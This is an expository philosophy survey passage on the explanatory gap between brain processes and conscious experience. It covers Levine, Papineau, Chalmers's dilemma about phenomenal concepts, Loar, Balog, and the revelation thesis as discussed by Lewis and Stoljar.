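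Chalmers and Jackson answered that we can still work out from other facts that Twain was Clemens. A man whose parents called him Samuel Clemens published *Huckleberry Finn* as Mark Twain, and what he did led to our present use of both names. Anyone who accepted these facts but denied that Clemens was Twain would be disagreeing about a name. We have no comparable way to work out that pain is a brain process. We would have to infer the identity from correlations and then use it to derive facts about pain, as a dualist uses her laws. They concluded that a materialist who relies on such an identity believes in fewer kinds of thing than a dualist does, but that her explanations have the same structure.

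Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, doubts that deriving an identity has any advantage over discovering it by observation. He argues that identities need no explanation, so a derivation can't provide one. We also don't need a derivation to justify our belief in an identity. Water and H2O both expand on freezing, for example, and this is good evidence that water is H2O, whether or not expansion is part of what "water" means. We don't need a derivation to explain how pain behaves either, because once we accept that pain is a certain brain process, the causes and effects of the process are the causes and effects of pain. Papineau can find nothing else that the identity fails to explain.

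Papineau thinks people feel a gap because they don't really believe the identity, even when they call themselves materialists. They say that brain processes "generate" or "give rise to" experiences, as fire gives rise to smoke. But H2O doesn't give rise to water, because it is water. Anyone who knows that Cicero and Tully were the same man finds it absurd to suppose that Cicero might have existed without Tully. Materialists ought to find a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences, equally absurd, yet at first even they think it possible. He compares this with knowing that the Earth moves while feeling that the ground is still.

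He is surely right that the phrase "give rise to" implies two things and so makes the question look harder than it is. But the attempt to derive the cook's pain didn't use that phrase and still stopped at the fifth step.

Levine agreed that it makes no sense to ask why a thing is itself. *The Explanatory Gap Account and Intelligibility of Explanation* (Kostić, 2011) describes the answer Levine gave in a 2001 book, where he called some identities "gappy". If we ask why there is water wherever there is H2O, "because water is H2O" is a complete answer. If we ask why a certain brain state comes with a certain feeling and are told that the feeling is the brain state, we can understand and even believe this, yet still sensibly ask how it could be so. Gappy identities give materialists an answer to Kripke and Chalmers, since we could then conceive of zombies even if zombies are impossible. But materialists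 who give this answer must admit that they still owe an explanation.

Kostić thinks Levine has found a gap only between two ways of describing one thing. Levine would need a separate argument that all intelligible explanations come from analysing concepts, and Kostić denies that they all do.

If Papineau is right, someone who believed the identity wholeheartedly would stop being puzzled, whereas Levine would expect the question to remain. The philosopher Richard Rorty thought that a community brought up on materialism would find nothing mysterious about mind and brain. But Papineau suspects that dualist feelings come from the way our minds work rather than from our upbringing. If so, nobody could believe the identity wholeheartedly, and we could never test his diagnosis this way.

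Many identity theorists who say that identities need no explanation also say that we should believe "pain is C-fibre stimulation" because it explains why the two go together. But Morris points out that if the statement means only that a thing is itself, it can't explain anything, and if it means more than that, the additional content might have an explanation. He suggests that one identity can explain another. For example, water is the stuff in this glass, and the stuff in this glass is H2O, so water is H2O. Explanations like this are shallow, because any two of the three statements would "explain" the third, and Morris doesn't think that identity theorists lose much by allowing them.

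The Twain example may also be a poor guide to scientific identities. *Type‐Identity Statements and the Explanatory Gap* argues that the rule against explaining identities is probably right for the proper names of individuals but fails when we identify a kind described in one theory with a kind described at another level. Lightning fits this proposal. It is reasonable to ask why lightning is an electrical discharge and not, say, burning gas, and the derivation from the hot channel answers the question. The identity theorist can similarly explain why a particular brain process makes the cook pull her hand away, but not yet why that process hurts.

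In the 2001 book Levine wrote that we have "excellent reason" to think that conscious experience must reduce to something physical, but that "we don't see how it could be". He has since become less sure that it must. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, in his later work he increasingly questions whether physicalism can ever explain experience, and he has moved towards strong emergentism, the view that experience depends on the brain but is something genuinely new.

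## Whether the difference lies only in our concepts

Many materialists now agree with Kripke and Levine that nobody can work out from a description of a brain that its owner is in pain, and that pain differs in this way from lightning. But they think the difference comes from how we think about pain, not from what pain is. Philosophers call this defence of materialism the phenomenal concept strategy. A phenomenal concept is a concept of an experience that a person gets by having the experience and attending to it. Someone who has had toothache can think of it as *that* feeling, while a dentist who has never had it can think about toothache only in other ways.

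The newer materialists think that a person picks out her pain by its feel, whereas Smart's topic-neutral descriptions didn't mention how a pain feels.

### What Mary learns

Frank Jackson's story about a scientist called Mary is the usual test case. She has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision there. When she goes outside and sees a red rose, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded in the 1980s that some facts are not physical.

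Materialists who use the strategy reply that Mary gains a new concept of something she could already think about. In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, Papineau argues that she had to leave the room to get this concept because it requires what he calls a sensory template, a stored pattern that later perceptions can match. Human beings acquire such templates only through sensory stimulation. A creature born with a template for red could have had the new thought while still in the room, so its case would give materialists no argument to answer.

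A blind physicist who gained her sight would likewise learn how lightning looks without learning anything new about the discharge. Her new knowledge is easy to explain, because how lightning looks is a fact about the observer. But Mary's discovery is itself about an experience, so the materialist has to say that Mary already knew the facts about that experience and has only found another way to think of it.

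### Loar's recognitional concepts

The strategy goes back to Brian Loar's paper "Phenomenal States" (1990, revised 1997). *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (Chalmers 2006) explains Loar's idea with the example of a desert walker who keeps noticing cacti of a certain sort. She doesn't know what they are called, but she can recognize more of them when she sees them. She has a recognitional concept of the species, whereas a botanist has a theoretical one. Her concept picks out the species through a separate property, how these cacti look to her.

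Loar held that phenomenal concepts are recognitional too, but that we don't apply them by way of some other property. A woman with a migraine recognizes it as "another one of those" by the feeling itself. Loar thought that this feeling is a property of her brain, and that she can recognize it without knowing that it is a brain property.

If pain is a brain process and people think about it with concepts of this kind, we should expect the three difficulties that critics have raised.

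Max Black objected that the sufferer must pick out a pain by a further, non-neural property. On Loar's account there is only one property, the hurtfulness, which the sufferer recognizes and the neuroscientist describes. In *What is a Phenomenal Concept?*, Janet Levin (not to be confused with Levine) sets out a similar view, on which phenomenal concepts work rather like "this" and "that". They refer without description, so they introduce no extra property whose nature we could dispute.

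Kripke could explain away the apparent contingency of lightning's identity with electrical discharge by separating lightning from how it looks, but he couldn't do the same for pain. We should expect this if we recognize pain only by the pain itself. We should also expect the identity of pain with a brain process to still seem contingent, because a person can't infer from either concept that the other applies. Similarly, the walker can't tell how a cactus's cells are arranged by recognizing the cactus.

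If the difference lies only in our concepts, we should also expect Levine's explanatory gap. We can derive thunder from a hot channel of air because we know roughly what thunder does. If our concept of hurting doesn't include what hurting does, we can't derive hurting from facts about nerve cells, however long the derivation.

At most, this shows that the difficulties are compatible with the identity theory. A dualist can say that we recognize a non-physical property in the same direct way. In *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts*, Polcyn objects that Loar never explains why the two concepts should pick out the same property. Loar's supporters could answer that other arguments give us reason to believe the identity, such as Lewis's argument that only something physical can make a person wince. The concepts would then only have to explain why the identity is so hard to see.

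### Papineau: using an experience to think about it

In *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), Papineau compared phenomenal concepts to quotation marks. We can refer to a word by putting it between quotation marks. He proposed that we refer to an experience in a similar way, with a thought of the form "the experience: ——", in which a current experience, or a copy of one in imagination, fills the blank.

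Papineau later gave up part of this account. The thought has to include a general notion of experience, and he couldn't see where we would get it. If we form it by noticing what seeing red and smelling roses have in common, we must already be able to think about those experiences. If it comes from everyday psychology, it includes the idea that experiences affect behaviour. Saying that a pain has no effects would then be a contradiction, but he thinks epiphenomenalism isn't contradictory, whatever else is wrong with it.

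His revised account starts with a bird in a garden. Someone sees the bird and stores a template, which she can reuse when she sees the bird again or imagines it. What she is thinking about depends on what sort of information she attaches to the template. If she notes that it has a missing claw, and expects this to be so next time, she is thinking about one particular bird. If she notes that it eats seeds and expects the same of others, she is thinking about the species. She may also note that what she is encountering stops when she shuts her eyes and goes fuzzy when she is tired. In that case she is using the same template to think about her visual experience. (He thinks pains work similarly, but leaves open whether they count as perceptions.)

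Both versions imply that thinking about an experience in this way uses the experience or a copy of it. Critics, including Tim Crane and Scott Sturgeon, objected that Mary can later think, truly, that she is neither having nor imagining *that* experience. Papineau answers that she can move the information from the template to a non-sensory mental file and use that file to think about the experience when it is absent.

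He uses the account to explain why people find it hard to believe that pain is a brain process. It goes like this:

1. Someone considers the claim that pain is "nociceptive-specific neuronal activity", meaning activity in nerve cells that respond only to harmful stimuli.
2. To think of the pain, she uses a pain or a faint copy of one.
3. To think of the neuronal activity, she uses nothing that feels like pain.
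4. The second thought therefore seems to leave the pain out.
5. She concludes that the second thought is about something else.

The last step is a mistake. A thought can be about measles without giving anyone measles. In the same way, a thought about neurons can be about a pain without containing any pain.

This leads Papineau to an unusual answer to Kripke, who assumed that the identity strikes us as contingent. Papineau thinks it simply strikes us as false. Somebody who believes that Cicero and Tully were two men will think that one could have existed without the other. We need a special explanation only for somebody who accepts that they were one man and still thinks they might have been two, perhaps because he is using "Cicero" to mean "the greatest Roman orator". If Papineau is right, materialists have to explain why a true identity seems false, which he thinks his five steps do, but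 they don't have to find an equivalent, for pain, of Kripke's imitation lightning.

Papineau also answers a relative of Chalmers's two-dimensional argument. People could understand the word "lightning" without knowing what lightning is, because its reference depended on what turned out to cause the flashes. No discovery could have made "pain" refer to something that doesn't hurt, so it may seem that anyone who understands "pain" must know what pain is. Papineau replies that "pain" can't change its reference because the concept has a pain built into it. Someone can use that pain as a sample without knowing what it is made of.

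The five steps don't cover every case. A physical account of Nagel's bat also seems to leave something out, although we have no copy of the bat's experience to compare it with. Papineau might say that we are extending to bats a habit we acquired from thinking about ourselves. That is possible, but then the feeling that something is missing doesn't depend on using the experience being explained.

### Chalmers's dilemma

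Chalmers argues that no account of phenomenal concepts, including any not yet proposed, can meet both of the materialist's requirements. The concepts must explain why we know what experiences are like but can't derive this from physics, and physics must explain how we come to have the concepts. If both requirements were met, we would have a physical explanation of why there is an explanatory gap, which he calls the next best thing to a physical explanation of consciousness.

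His argument uses zombies, but it assumes only that we can coherently conceive of them, which most materialists of this school accept, and not that they are possible. He asks whether a zombie would have the concepts in question. To avoid settling the matter by definition, he describes the concepts without mentioning experience, for example as concepts that people use when they attend to their own inner states.

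1. Suppose we can conceive of a physical duplicate of us that lacks these concepts. Then the physical facts don't make it clear why we have them, and there is a new gap, between the brain and the concepts, as wide as the old one.
2. Suppose we can't. Then any zombie we conceive of has the concepts. But a zombie doesn't share our situation, because it has no experiences to know about. So the concepts don't explain our situation.

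The second part needs some defence, since a zombie talks just as we do. Chalmers imagines two zombies arguing. One says that they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond what their brains do, and the other denies it. According to dualists and these materialists, the first speaker would be right in our world, but among zombies the second seems to be right. Chalmers also imagines Zombie Mary, who leaves her room and sees a rose. She can now sort red things from green ones and think "I am in this state now", but there is nothing it is like for her to see red, so she doesn't find out what it is like.

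A materialist might say that the real Mary learns only "I am in this state now." Knowing this is like knowing what time it is, which a person with a complete history of the world could still fail to know. Chalmers replies that Mary's ignorance is of another kind, because someone else with all the physical facts would know which state Mary is in but could still be ignorant of what seeing red is like for her, just as she was.

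Chalmers thinks that Loar's account explains our situation but that physics doesn't explain Loar's concepts. Loar assumed that a person can know a brain property through the property itself, and never said how neurons could do this. Papineau's account has the opposite problem, because physics can explain his concepts but they don't explain our situation. Suppose an engineer builds a system that can embed one of its own states, N, in a thought of the form "that state: N". If she replaces N with another state, M, that has the same causes and effects, nothing in the system's thinking should change. So there is no reason to expect the system to know anything about what N is like in itself.

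Chalmers claims that these accounts give a materialist no help against the arguments for dualism. He doesn't claim here that materialism is false, and a materialist with other reasons for her view can adopt one of the accounts to fill it out.

### Replies to the dilemma

Papineau accepts both halves of the dilemma but denies that either harms his position. A phenomenal concept uses an experience, and we can think about that experience either by having it or by describing the brain. If we think about the concept by having the experience, we can conceive of a physical duplicate without the concept, so there is a second gap. But we can explain this gap exactly as we explained the first, because our thought about neurons doesn't contain the feeling. Chalmers objects that this explanation is circular or never ends. Papineau replies that he is happy to repeat it as often as Chalmers asks.

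If we think about the concept in physical terms, zombies have it too. Papineau agrees, and adds that everything he has said about us would be true of them. Zombie Mary would have to see a rose to get her new concept, and zombies would be inclined to think that brain science leaves something out. This doesn't trouble him, because he thinks a physical duplicate of a person would be conscious. On his view, when we imagine one that isn't, we are imagining something impossible, so we can't use it to show that the explanation is incomplete.

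Papineau has more difficulty with creatures made of silicon whose states have the same causes and effects as ours. He suspects that they would be conscious, but allows for the sake of argument that they wouldn't. Their concepts would then refer to some other range of states, which he calls "schmonscious", and they would know about those states just as we know about our experiences. Silicon philosophers could complain that we lack something they have. Chalmers objects that when we conceive of a creature without consciousness, we conceive of one with no inner life, not one with a different inner life. His objection seems strong for pain, because if a silicon patient's state doesn't hurt, it is hard to believe that he knows as much about it as a human patient knows about her pain.

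Murillo-Lara (2023), in *Leaving the Dream Behind*, argues that Chalmers has misunderstood why zombies can't be in our situation. They can't because they lack a kind of mental state that we have. A man with no brother can't know his brother's birthday, but memory can still explain how other people know their brothers' birthdays. This is a fair criticism of the second half of the dilemma taken alone. However, it relies partly on the experience itself to explain our situation, and materialists had hoped that the concepts would be enough, because they could explain the concepts physically.

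Balog's (2012) *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* starts from an account close to Papineau's earlier one. On this account, it doesn't generally matter which nerve cells make up a thought about water, so long as the thought has the right connection with water. But when someone thinks of their present pain as *this* feeling, the pain is part of the thought, and that is why the thought refers to it. Their thoughts about past pains and other people's pains depend on thoughts of this kind.

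Unlike Papineau, Balog thinks that a purely physical description of these concepts doesn't explain our situation. To explain it, we have to mention that there is something it is like to have the pain inside the thought, and physics doesn't explain the concepts when we describe them that way. So she agrees with Chalmers that neither description gives materialists the concepts they wanted, ones that physics explains and that also explain our situation. But she denies that this refutes materialism, because both descriptions may be of one fact, and we may be able to explain a fact under one description but not under another. In her view, Chalmers has found another gap in explanation, and such a gap could exist even if all the facts were physical.

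Balog then argues that the dualist needs a principle to infer a non-physical fact from a gap in explanation. If that principle is true, it is true a priori, so we could refute it by describing a coherent case in which it fails. She offers a purely physical world whose inhabitants have the kind of concepts she describes and are therefore puzzled about their experiences. The dualist will reply that the principle makes this case incoherent. Each side can defend itself if allowed to assume what the other denies, and Balog calls the result a stalemate. She doubts that experiments could settle the dispute, and thinks we can only compare the two views as wholes, by their simplicity and how much they explain. Smart reached much the same conclusion in 1959.

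A stalemate is enough for a materialist who wants only to show that her view is consistent, but the scientific identities face no such stalemate. Balog admits that it makes sense to suppose that pain merely accompanies a brain process, but not that water merely accompanies H2O. Her theory of concepts is meant to explain this difference.

### Does a pain reveal its own nature?

The disagreement about Black's objection ended with the dualist claiming that direct awareness of a pain tells us what kind of property its hurtfulness is. Philosophers call the general form of this claim revelation. In the notes *Lewis On Revelation* (2005), Stoljar states it as the claim that someone who has an experience knows, or is in a position to know, all of its essential properties. Only its accidental properties, such as when it happened or what caused it, are left for her to discover.

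Few other things reveal themselves in this way. A man with a diamond in his pocket doesn't thereby learn that it is made of carbon, and people watched lightning for thousands of years without learning that it was electrical. The identity theorists' comparison requires pain to be like the diamond, with a nature that the person who has it may know nothing about. If revelation is true, the comparison fails, by this argument:

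1. Someone in pain is in a position to know everything essential to pain, just from being in pain.
2. If pain is a certain brain process, then it is essential to pain to be that process.
3. Nobody can tell just from being in pain that it is that process.
4. So pain is not that process.

Kripke gave identity theorists reason to accept the premise about essence, since he argued that true identities of this kind are necessary. In a 2007 paper, Martine Nida-Rümelin argued against materialism from a version of revelation on which anyone with a phenomenal concept of a property grasps what having that property consists in. Liu (2020), in *Explaining the Intuition of Revelation*, cites her and a 2017 book by Philip Goff, whose version adds that the person is as good as certain that the experience exists.

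David Lewis, a materialist, gave the best-known statement of the thesis in *Should a Materialist Believe in Qualia?* (1995), where he called it the Identification Thesis and rejected it. It implies that if an experience has a certain quality, the person having it knows exactly which quality it is, and her knowledge rules out every other candidate. Lewis pointed out that, by this thesis, if the quality were essentially the firing of C-fibres, she would know that her C-fibres were firing. But people who have never heard of neurons feel pain without knowing this.

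Lewis thought this thesis was part of the ordinary notion of experience, because so many philosophers find it obvious. Materialists must therefore say that nothing fits the ordinary notion perfectly. But he thought some brain states probably come close enough to deserve the name, and he stressed how little the materialist gives up. Adams (1995), whose argument for the existence of God had prompted Lewis's paper, replied that the materialist gives up "much too much".

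Stoljar doubts that our ordinary notion of pain includes the thesis that a person in pain knows everything essential to pain. The thesis is easy to confuse with weaker claims, such as that a person in pain always knows that she is in pain, or always understands what pain is. These claims may be true, but neither implies the thesis. Ordinary people think that goats feel pain, but hardly that a goat could work out the metaphysics of pain. Nor would one expect a principle about essences to be obvious. Stoljar also points out that the argument from this thesis would refute almost any theory on which experience has an underlying nature, physical or not.

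Revelation also pushes its supporters towards epiphenomenalism, as Goff (2020) admits in *Revelation, consciousness+ and the phenomenal powers view*. When we attend to our experiences, we don't seem to find that they are causal by nature. If attending to them shows us their whole nature, then causing things is no part of it, and it becomes harder to say that pain makes us wince.

A materialist still has to explain why it is so tempting to think that having a pain reveals its nature. Liu notes that the truth of this thesis would explain its appeal, and examines a rival explanation based on Derk Pereboom's hypothesis that introspection misrepresents our experiences as having qualities they lack. Identity theorists would find that hard to accept, because they want to say that the hurtfulness of pain is real and is in the brain. Balog's explanation requires them to give up less. A pain does reveal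 its nature in the sense that the person having it has the very property she is thinking about and knows what it is like, but she isn't thinking about that property as a physical one, so in another sense its nature isn't revealed. If she confuses the two senses, she will think that the pain has revealed its whole nature.

Lewis suspected that Kripke's remark that we pick out pain by its immediate feel relied on revelation. Stoljar disagrees, arguing that Kripke needs only the claim that someone who understands what pain is knows that it is *this*, whereas someone who understands what heat is knows that it is the cause of certain sensations. Someone can know that pain is *this* without knowing its nature, just as someone can know that a man is a burglar without knowing who he is. So an identity theorist can reject revelation and say that pain has a hidden nature, but she still has to answer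 Kripke.
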